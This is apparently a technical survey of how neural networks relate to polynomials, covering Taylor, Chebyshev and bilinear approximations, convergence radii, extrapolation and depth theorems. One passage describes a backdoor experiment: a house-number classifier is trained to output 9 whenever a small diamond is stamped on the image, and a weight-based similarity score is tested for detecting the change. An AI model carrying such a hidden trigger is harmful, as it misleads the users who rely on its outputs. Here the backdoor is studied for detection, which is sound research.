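Morala and colleagues generated 500 data points from 4x_1 − 3x_2x_3 plus a little noise, and used them to train networks with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units. The polynomial closely matched the predictions of a network trained with the constraint, but not those of a network trained without it. When the coefficients were averaged over ten constrained networks, the largest were those of x_2x_3 and x_1, the two terms used to generate the data.

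In a larger simulation with one to seven hidden layers, the polynomials also matched sigmoid and softplus networks well. But those networks had not learned the data properly, so the polynomials also fit the data poorly.

On real data, the coefficients can help explain what a network has learned. For house prices in Boston, the variables with the largest coefficients included the number of rooms, which raised the predicted price, and the local crime rate, which lowered it. For Covertype, a dataset that uses 54 variables to predict which of seven types of forest covers a patch of land, Morala and colleagues compared three degrees:

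| Degree | Coefficients per forest type | Same prediction as the network | Mean squared error for spruce/fir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 99.3% | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.3% | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 29,260 | 95.3% | 0.0501 |

The linear polynomial did about as well as the quadratic, so this network was close to linear, and we can learn little from the test about strongly nonlinear networks. The cubic's error was roughly ten times the quadratic's for six of the seven forest types. Morala and colleagues explain that higher-degree Taylor polynomials become inaccurate faster outside their useful range. Discarding high-degree terms, as in the example of x − x³, may also have contributed to the cubic's error.

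They did not test images, where every pixel would be a variable, and say that this would require changes to the implementation.

### Polynomials with guaranteed errors

Sanchirico, Jiao and Nataraj (2020), in *AMITE*, developed an expansion that works on any chosen interval and comes with an exact formula for its error. It starts by writing the activation function as a mixture of waves:

tanh(v) = ∫ sin(ξv)/sinh(πξ/2) dξ, with ξ running from 0 to ∞.

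Replacing the sine with its Taylor polynomial and integrating over all frequencies ξ gives the usual Taylor series of tanh, with its limited range. The range is limited because, at high frequencies, ξv is too large for the sine's Taylor polynomial to be accurate. AMITE therefore leaves out frequencies above a cutoff that depends on the degree and the interval. A similar formula for |v| extends the method to ReLU.

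The drawback is lower accuracy. For tanh on the interval from −20 to 20, the error formula for the degree-51 polynomial gives a maximum error of about 0.2, while a Chebyshev approximation of the same degree has an error of about 0.02.

If we know the error, we can carry it through the network. A Taylor model is a polynomial together with an interval guaranteed to contain its error. Combining the models for all the units gives limits that the network's output cannot exceed for any input in a given range. An engineer might need such limits for a network that controls an aircraft's acceleration.

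Sanchirico and colleagues tested this on networks with three inputs and three to seven layers. Taylor models built from ordinary Taylor series diverged in many cases, while those built with AMITE gave finite limits over wider input ranges. They also calculated limits for four ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 12,000 units, which took 264 seconds per network on average.

### The best linear fit replaces each unit with its average slope

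Belrose and Rigg take the other approach and minimise the average squared error over normally distributed inputs. Let the network be f(x) = c_1σ(y_1) + … + c_mσ(y_m), where y_j = w_j·x + b_j, and let S be the table of covariances between the inputs. By the standard formula for linear regression, the best linear fit α + β·x has

β = S^(−1) Cov(x, f(x)),

where Cov(x, f(x)) lists the covariance of each input with the output.

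Stein's lemma makes this covariance easy to calculate. If z is a standard normal variable, its density p satisfies p′(z) = −z·p(z). Integrating by parts then shows that the average of z·g(z) equals the average of g′(z), provided g doesn't grow too fast. Rescaling z to match a unit's total y gives

Cov(y, σ(y)) = Var(y) · (average of σ′(y)).

Each input x_i is a multiple of y, with factor Cov(x_i, y)/Var(y), plus a part that is independent of y. The independent part has no covariance with σ(y), so

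Cov(x_i, σ(y)) = Cov(x_i, y) · (average of σ′(y)).

(Belrose and Rigg print the average of x_i·σ(y) on the left, which is correct only if x_i has mean zero.)

For y = w·x + b, the covariances Cov(x_i, y) form the vector Sw. The S^(−1) in the regression formula cancels S, which leaves

β = c_1s_1w_1 + … + c_ms_mw_m,

where s_j is the average slope of σ at unit j. The best linear fit therefore replaces each unit with a straight line that has the unit's average slope. For ReLU, this slope is the probability that the unit's total is positive. A unit that is active on 90% of inputs contributes 0.9 times what it would contribute without the activation function.

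### Adding the quadratic terms

A quadratic fit is also a linear regression if we treat every product x_kx_l as an extra input. The regression requires averages such as that of σ(y)x_kx_l, which involve three related normal variables. Belrose and Rigg write x_k = α_k + β_ky + ε_k, where ε_k is independent of y, and do the same for x_l. Multiplying out reduces everything to averages of σ(y), yσ(y) and y²σ(y), each an integral over one variable. (Their printed formula multiplies α_kα_l by the covariance of ε_k and ε_l where it should add them.)

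If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the quadratic part is simply

½(c_1k_1(w_1·x)² + … + c_mk_m(w_m·x)²),

where k_j is the average second derivative of σ at unit j. For ReLU, whose slope changes only at the kink, k_j is the probability density of the unit's total at 0. With one unbiased unit and a weight vector of length 1, this gives the coefficient 0.199 found earlier.

### Belrose and Rigg's experiment on handwritten digits

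Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. They modelled the images of each digit as a normal distribution and measured how well polynomials matched the network's outputs on the combined distribution. Even at the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance.

The linear fit began to worsen sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept worsening until about step 4,000. The quadratic fit stayed nearly level over the same period. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network first learned mostly linear features and then quadratic ones. This interpretation is reasonable, but the curves come from one shallow architecture and an easy task.

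They also tested whether the linear fit had found directions that the network depends on. The fit has ten outputs, one per digit, so it responds to at most ten of the 784 directions in the input space. Removing the four most important directions from every image cut the original network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten reduced it to about chance, although people could still read the digits. This shows that the directions matter to the network, but not that the polynomial predicts its output accurately on unusual images.

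A quadratic in 784 inputs has 307,720 products of two inputs, counting squares. Their covariance table has about 95 billion entries, too many for the memory of a high-end GPU. Belrose and Rigg therefore calculated the quadratic for independent standard normal inputs, where all the covariances between different products are zero. They then improved it by gradient descent on samples from their model of the digits. A cubic would add 80.6 million products of three inputs.

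A polynomial can explain most of the variance in a network's output and still be far off on a particular input. If it explains 95%, the average squared error is 5% of the output's variance, so the polynomial could be off by a full standard deviation on up to one input in 20, or by more than 200 standard deviations on one in a million. AMITE's guaranteed intervals rule out such errors, but Sanchirico and colleagues calculated them for deep networks with only three input variables.

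### Polynomials in place of a language model's layers

Each layer of a standard transformer contains an attention step and an MLP, which is a network with one hidden layer. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP at a time with its best linear fit on 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In GPT-2 Large, this raised perplexity by between 0.38% and 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was 1.9% at the least affected layer and 513% at the first.

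A small increase in perplexity doesn't necessarily mean the linear fit was accurate, because each MLP only adds a correction to a signal that continues to the next layer anyway. In GPT-2 Small, removing the last MLP raised perplexity by only 16.9%. The increases from replacing several layers could also add up. Balogh replaced four MLPs in GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps and trained the rest of the model further, which lowered perplexity by 10.2% compared with the original, but further training without the replacement lowered it by 14.8%.

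In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the error left by a linear fit of MLP layers in GPT-2 Small, using the 10% of tokens where that error was largest. On new tokens, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the remaining variance at layer 9 and 26% at layer 11. Balogh argues that these MLPs work more like switches than smooth curves, though the clearest switching pattern did not reappear in two larger GPT-2 models.

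These results are strong evidence against quadratics for these tokens, but weaker evidence against higher degrees. Balogh first reduced the inputs to 50 variables. A general quadratic in 50 variables has 1,326 coefficients and a general cubic has 23,426, while only about 7,000 tokens were available for fitting. A cubic fit could therefore fail for lack of data, even if a good cubic exists.

The low figures are compatible with the 95% on MNIST because they measure only what a linear fit leaves unexplained, on the hardest tokens and on real text.

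### Training layers that are already quadratic

Another option is to build the network from bilinear layers, which are exactly quadratic and need no approximation. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) shows how to interpret such a layer from its weights.

Without biases, any output of the layer, or any weighted sum of outputs, is a sum of terms q_ijx_ix_j. The coefficients form a symmetric table Q, since x_ix_j = x_jx_i. Every symmetric table has perpendicular eigenvectors v_1, v_2, … of length 1, with eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, …, such that

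Σ q_ijx_ix_j = λ_1(v_1·x)² + λ_2(v_2·x)² + …

The product xy equals ½((x + y)/√2)² − ½((x − y)/√2)², so its eigenvectors point along the two diagonals, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The eigenvectors of a quadratic polynomial whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value are the input patterns that affect the output most.

In classifiers for MNIST, these eigenvectors looked like pen strokes. For the digit 5, the strongest ones responded to the horizontal stroke at the top. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all the accuracy, and networks trained separately had similar ones. Without added noise during training, some eigenvectors concentrated on pixels at the edge of the image, which was a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used those pixels to construct a pattern by hand that made the network misclassify digits.

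In a small language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a calculation that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word after a negation such as "not". One of its outputs makes positive words such as "good" more likely. This output is large only when the current word is a negation and the model is otherwise leaning towards a negative next word, so it depends on a product of the two. An approximation using only the two strongest eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual output, or 0.76 counting only inputs where the output was active. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example. In models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most of the features they examined, again counting only inputs where the feature was active.

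Reading one layer this way doesn't explain a whole deep network. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows like d^L for a model with L layers of width d, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for six layers of width 512. To avoid this, Pearce and colleagues study one layer at a time and use a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to choose which outputs to examine. The sparse autoencoder is trained on data, so the analysis no longer relies on the weights alone.

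### The cost of bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues compared three types of layer in a language model with about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReGLU and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With equal training time, the differences nearly disappeared, because bilinear layers run faster.

Pearce and colleagues converted the gated layers of TinyLlama, a trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, into bilinear layers without training from scratch. This contradicts the later claim in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) that getting a bilinear layer requires training from scratch because gated layers with an activation function remain the default in deployed models. TinyLlama's gates use the function x·sigmoid(βx) with β = 1. The researchers gradually lowered β to 0, where the function becomes x/2 and the layer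 becomes bilinear. After 400 million tokens of further training, the loss was about 0.05 higher (about 5% higher perplexity) than for the same model trained further without the change. The converted model's attention steps and normalisation are still not polynomials.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes patterns in a trained model's internal activations by fitting quadratic functions to them, without retraining the model or replacing any of its layers.

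### Comparing polynomial networks from their weights

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, also replaced softmax attention with products, which makes each attention layer a polynomial of degree 5. For two networks made entirely of polynomial layers, their method calculates the average product of the networks' outputs over normally distributed inputs exactly from the weights. It works layer by layer, without writing out the full polynomial, and gives a similarity score between −1 and 1. They used this score to follow the training of a two-layer attention-only language model.

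They also tested whether the score could detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. They trained a bilinear classifier to read house numbers. Then they continued training with a small black diamond stamped on some of the images, and labelled those images as 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was still 81%.

To measure how visible the change was, they took the average similarity between versions of the network on the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity between versions on opposite sides. The gap was only 0.09 when they compared outputs on clean images. It was 0.62 on stamped images, but this test requires knowing the trigger in advance. The weight-based score gave a gap of 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for the digit 9.

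If the score is exactly 1, one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every input. Because the score is an average, two networks that score just below 1 could still differ greatly on rare inputs.

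## Is a deep network a polynomial of very high or infinite degree?

A deep network with the usual activation functions is not a polynomial of any finite degree, unless its output reduces to w·x + b. "Infinite degree" is closer to the truth, because a network of smooth units equals a power series near every input. However, that series may converge only very close to the input. It is more accurate to say that some networks are close to polynomials of fairly low degree on typical inputs.

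### Networks grow too slowly to be polynomials

If a network built from sigmoid, tanh, ReLU, GELU or SiLU units equals a polynomial for all inputs, that polynomial must have the form w·x + b. These activations all satisfy |σ(t)| ≤ 1 + |t|, and sums and compositions of functions that grow at most linearly also grow at most linearly. The network therefore grows no faster than a multiple of 1 + ‖x‖ at any depth, while every polynomial of degree 2 or more eventually exceeds any such bound. A sigmoid or tanh network has a bounded output, so the only polynomial it can equal is a constant.

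These degenerate cases do exist, as in the identities ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x and, for the sigmoid, σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1.

The claim also fails on small regions. If a sigmoid, tanh, GELU or SiLU network equals a polynomial on some small ball, it equals that polynomial everywhere, because both are analytic. A ReLU network equals a polynomial on each of its flat-sided regions, but that polynomial always has the form w·x + b.

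### What happens when polynomials replace every activation

We can turn a network into a polynomial by replacing each activation function with a polynomial of degree p. With L hidden layers, the result has degree up to p^L. For p = 7 and ten hidden layers, the degree can reach 282,475,249.

The approximation errors also pass from layer to layer. Suppose that σ is never steeper than s, that the absolute values of each unit's input weights add up to at most A, and that the polynomial is within η of σ over the range of totals the units receive. If one layer's outputs are off by at most e, the next layer's totals are off by at most Ae. The exact activation function would turn this into an error of at most sAe, and the polynomial adds up to η. After L layers, the error is at most

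η(1 + sA + (sA)² + … + (sA)^(L−1)).

The last term comes from the first layer, whose error passes through all the later layers. With ten layers, the total is at most 10η if sA = 1, 1,023η if sA = 2, and about 1.1 billion times η if sA = 10.

Telgarsky used the mildest case, sA = 1, to replace ReLU units with rational functions. The same argument works for polynomials, but their degrees are enormous. To keep the total error of ten layers below 0.01, each polynomial must be within about 0.001 of ReLU, which requires a degree of about 140. The whole network then becomes a polynomial of degree 140¹⁰, or about 3 × 10²¹.

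Actual errors can be much smaller than these bounds. Llama-3-8B's perplexity barely changed when polynomials with an average degree of 23 replaced SiLU in its 32 layers. Multiplying out 32 layers of degree 23 would give a polynomial of degree about 4 × 10⁴³, but this is unnecessary because the computer evaluates the layers one at a time.

The bounds also assume that every total stays within the range where the polynomial is accurate. Outside that range, the errors can grow rapidly. For example, the earlier degree-7 approximation of the sigmoid turns an input of 8 into about −18.5. Applying it a second time gives about 13,000, and a third time gives about −10²⁴, whereas applying the real sigmoid three times gives 0.675.

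### A network of 20 units that needs degree 1,024

Approximating a deep network with a polynomial sometimes requires a very high degree. The sawtooth g_m, which ReLU networks use to build x², has 2^m straight pieces and alternates between 0 and 1 at 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points. A polynomial with an error below 1/2 must be below 1/2 wherever the sawtooth is 0 and above 1/2 wherever it is 1. It therefore crosses 1/2 at least 2^m times, so its degree is at least 2^m. For example, a ReLU network with ten layers of two units each can compute g_10, but no polynomial of degree below 1,024 approximates g_10 better than the constant 1/2 does.

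Measuring the average error instead doesn't help much. The sawtooth and the horizontal line at height 1/2 enclose a triangle of area 1/2^(m+2) between each pair of neighbouring crossings. A polynomial of degree 256 crosses the line at most 256 times. For m = 10, this leaves at least 255 triangles where the polynomial stays on the opposite side of the line from the sawtooth, so its average error is at least 255/4,096, or about 0.06.

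A polynomial of high degree can still be simple to compute. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 1,024 also swings between −1 and 1 about a thousand times, and applying 2t² − 1 ten times in a row computes it exactly. Written as a sum of powers, it has 513 terms, and the absolute values of their coefficients add up to about 5 × 10³⁹¹, which is too large for double precision. So even when a network is a polynomial, expanding it into a sum of powers can destroy the structure that made it compact.

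### Power series that converge only nearby

Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and SiLU are analytic, and so are sums and compositions of analytic functions. A network of these units therefore equals a power series near every input. This is the most literal sense in which a network could be a polynomial of infinite degree.

The range over which the Taylor series converges depends on the weights. The poles of tanh nearest to 0 are at ±iπ/2. An input weight of 10 moves them to ±iπ/20, so the series of tanh(10x) converges only for |x| below π/20, or about 0.157. At x = 0.2 the true value is 0.964, but the partial sums begin 2, −0.67, 3.6, −3.3, and their error keeps growing.

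Expanding around another point a doesn't solve the problem. The radius of convergence there is √(a² + (π/20)²), which grows as a moves away from 0, but for positive a the series still doesn't converge anywhere left of −0.157. The same limit applies on the right for negative a, so no single power series equals tanh(10x) on the whole interval from −1 to 1.

Adding layers can bring the singularities closer even if no weight exceeds 1. A composition f(g(x)) can be singular where g is singular, and also where g takes a value at which f is singular. Take tanh(tanh(x)) as an example. On the imaginary axis, tanh(iy) = i·tan(y), so the inner tanh has its first pole at y = π/2 ≈ 1.571. The outer tanh has a pole where tan(y) = π/2, which happens sooner, at y ≈ 1.004. The radius of convergence is therefore about 1.004. For ten tanh units in a row, it is about 0.40.

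Large weights make this much worse. For tanh(10·tanh(10x)), the radius is about 0.0156, a tenth of the radius for one unit with the same weight. (In wider networks, singularities can also cancel, as they do in σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1.)

GELU is an exception because it has no poles. A plain network of exact GELU units therefore equals a single power series for every input, whatever its weights. Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, points out that this is not true of a common shortcut for computing GELU,

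½x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))),

because the tanh brings its poles with it. The nearest ones are about 2.8 from 0. On ordinary inputs the two versions are almost indistinguishable, so the radius of convergence tells us little about how a function behaves on real numbers.

A ReLU network has no Taylor series at a kink because it has no derivative there. Elsewhere, the series is w·x + b, which converges everywhere but doesn't match the network outside the linear region containing the expansion point. For example, the Taylor series of ReLU at x = 1 is x, but ReLU is 0 for all negative inputs.

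An infinite sum of polynomials other than a power series can still represent a network over a whole interval. For example, the Chebyshev series of tanh(10x) converges on the interval from −1 to 1, and its error shrinks by a factor of about 1.17 with each added degree. In this sense a network has infinite degree, but by Weierstrass's theorem so do |x| and functions far more irregular than any network.

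### Attention and normalisation divide

Transformers also contain softmax and normalisation, which are not polynomials either. Softmax turns scores s_1, …, s_n into weights e^(s_i)/(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)). With two scores, the first weight is the sigmoid of s_1 − s_2. An attention layer can therefore introduce the sigmoid's poles even if every activation function in the network is an exact GELU.

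Sao gives a simple bound for any number of scores. Suppose the scores change linearly along some direction, and let Δ be the difference between the fastest and slowest rates of change. Then the softmax denominator is not zero at any complex step t with |t| < π/Δ. To see why, write t = u + iy. Each term of the denominator is a positive number times e^(ia_k·y), where a_k is the rate of change of that score. If we draw the terms as arrows in the plane, their angles differ by at most Δ|y|, which is less than π because |y| ≤ |t|. The arrows therefore all point to the same side of some line through the origin, so they can't add up to zero.

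Sao applied the bound to training, where the loss contains the same kind of denominator and the step is a change in the weights. Sao trained six small networks and moved each a single step of varying length. None lost its accuracy when the step was below the bound, and accuracy mostly collapsed at steps between one and ten times the bound. The experiment supports the scale 1/Δ, but not necessarily the explanation in terms of singularities, because Sao derives the same scale without complex numbers.

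Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small positive constant. Applied to the two numbers t and −t, it turns the first into

t/√(t² + ε).

With ε = 0.00001, this function rises sharply from nearly −1 to nearly 1 as t passes through 0. It is singular at t = ±i√ε, so its Taylor series at 0 converges only for |t| below about 0.003. The Taylor series at t = 1 has a radius of convergence of about 1, so the small radius is mainly a problem for lists whose entries are almost equal.

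A transformer can still have a local power series. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) explains that softmax and layer normalisation with ε > 0 are analytic at every real input because their denominators stay positive. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that transformers with a fixed input length are analytic. These results need analytic activation functions, so they don't cover ReLU.

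### Far from the data

Networks and polynomials differ most outside the region where they approximate each other. The table compares three functions that agree to within about 0.01 between −4 and 4: the sigmoid, a ReLU network that joins points on the sigmoid with eight straight pieces, and the degree-7 polynomial given above.

| Input | Sigmoid | ReLU network | Polynomial of degree 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
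| 8 | 0.9997 | 1.10 | −18.5 |
| 16 | 1.0000 | 1.34 | about −4,400 |
| 40 | 1.0000 | 2.04 | about −3.1 million |

The same pattern holds with many inputs. Along a ray from the origin, the weighted sum in each first-layer sigmoid unit either stays constant or goes to plus or minus infinity. Each unit's output therefore approaches a fixed value, and so does the network's. A ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line along each ray, because it has only finitely many linear regions. A polynomial that isn't constant grows without bound along almost every ray. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) describes this growth for networks built from products, whose output along a ray is a polynomial of limited degree in the distance from the origin.

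*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that the predictions of trained ReLU networks become linear almost immediately outside the range of the training data. It also proved that two-layer ReLU networks converge quickly to a linear function along each direction. A ReLU network can therefore continue a trend correctly outside that range only if the trend is nearly linear.

GELU units behave like ReLU units far from zero, so a single unit grows on one side and flattens on the other. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a trained GELU network diverged on both sides, as we would expect from a network with both positive and negative input weights, since a unit with a negative input weight grows on the left.

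Adding layer normalisation can prevent the growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained small ReLU networks on data from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the data, the plain networks continued in straight lines, while those with one layer normalisation soon levelled off, wherever that layer was placed. Levelling off is safer than growing without limit, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, since the plain network extrapolated the straight-line data correctly.

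If all the information in a network passes through a layer normalisation, its output is bounded for any fixed weights, because the normalised vector has a limited length. Ziomek and colleagues proved a stronger bound for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. It limits the average prediction over random starting weights, and it depends only on the architecture and the training data. They also showed that this result depends on training, because no single bound covers all the weights that fit the data equally well.

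### Low-degree polynomials on average

The best case for the polynomial view comes from a theorem that Ren and colleagues proved in July 2026. It shows that, under certain conditions, a network with a fixed number of layers is close on average to a polynomial whose degree is far below the number of inputs d. The conditions are:

- The inputs are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
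- The number of hidden layers L stays fixed as d grows, and the widths grow no faster than some power of d.
- No layer's weights stretch a vector by more than a factor C, and the list of output weights has length at most 1.
- The activation functions have bounded first and second derivatives, are analytic within a fixed distance of the real line, and grow there no faster than a power.

Sigmoid, tanh and GELU meet the last condition, but ReLU doesn't because of its kink. The stretching condition holds with a fixed C for standard random starting weights if neighbouring layers have similar widths, but it may not hold after training.

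For fixed C, L and activation functions, the degree is at most a constant times

(log d)^((2L + 2)·L·(2^L + 1)),

and the root-mean-square error can be as small as any chosen power of 1/d. The exponent is 12 for one hidden layer, 60 for two and 216 for three. A power of log d eventually grows more slowly than any power of d, so for large enough d the degree is far below √d.

"Large enough" here means far more inputs than any real network has. Every function of d inputs that are all +1 or −1 is a polynomial of degree at most d, because x_i² = 1 removes the higher powers, so the theorem is informative only if its bound is below d. Ignoring constants, the bound for one hidden layer, (log d)^12, is below d only when d exceeds about 10²⁰. For two hidden layers, d must exceed about 10¹⁵³. The true degrees may be much lower, since the proof uses simple bounds rather than sharp ones, but the theorem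 gives no useful bound on them for a network with 784 inputs.

The theorem also allows C to grow with d, but only slightly. With two hidden layers, C must stay below d^(1/4096), which is about 1.003 for a million inputs.

### Why rare inputs make the proof difficult

Ren and colleagues replace each activation function with a Chebyshev approximation on an interval around the unit's average total. As long as every total stays in its interval, errors grow by at most a fixed factor per layer, much as in the bound above. With a fixed number of layers, a slightly higher degree offsets this growth.

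The difficulty is the rare inputs that push some total out of its interval, where the polynomials can become very large. Ren and colleagues show that the totals have thin tails, like those of a normal distribution, so the probability of leaving an interval of half-width R is roughly e^(−R²). But a wider interval needs a polynomial of higher degree, and composing the layers multiplies these degrees. With two or more hidden layers that all use the same R, the polynomial's possible size outside the intervals grows faster than the probability shrinks as R increases.

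The solution is to choose the intervals one at a time, starting from the last layer. An error in an early layer passes through more polynomials, so early layers need wider intervals to make such errors rarer. Each additional layer roughly squares the degree, apart from factors of log d, which explains the 2^L in the exponent.

### What greater depth adds

Ren and colleagues use the theorem to construct functions that networks of fixed depth cannot approximate. With eight inputs, the construction combines three sums:

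- x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8
- x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7x_8
- x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7x_8

Weights make each sum contribute equally to the target's average square, which is 1. d is always a power of 2, and for larger d the construction continues in the same way up to the product of all d inputs.

At least a third of the target's average square comes from products of √d or more inputs. Different products are uncorrelated when the inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so polynomials of degree below √d cannot capture any of this part. For large enough d, every network that meets the conditions therefore has a root-mean-square error of at least 1/4 on the target.

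A network with log₂ d + 1 layers, trained layer by layer as described earlier, can learn the target efficiently by multiplying features in pairs. That network has an unusual design, but Ren and colleagues convert it into an ordinary one with log₂ d + 3 layers that meets every condition except fixed depth. The difference in what the networks can approximate therefore comes from depth, not from larger weights or less regular activation functions.

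The deep network that learns this target uses only products and sums, so it is itself a polynomial, and the separation is between polynomials of low and high degree. This is also compatible with the sawtooth, because the sawtooth needs more layers or steeper slopes to produce more teeth, while the theorem fixes the depth and limits how much each layer can stretch its input. For one hidden layer, Attali's barrier leads to a similar conclusion about the largest error.
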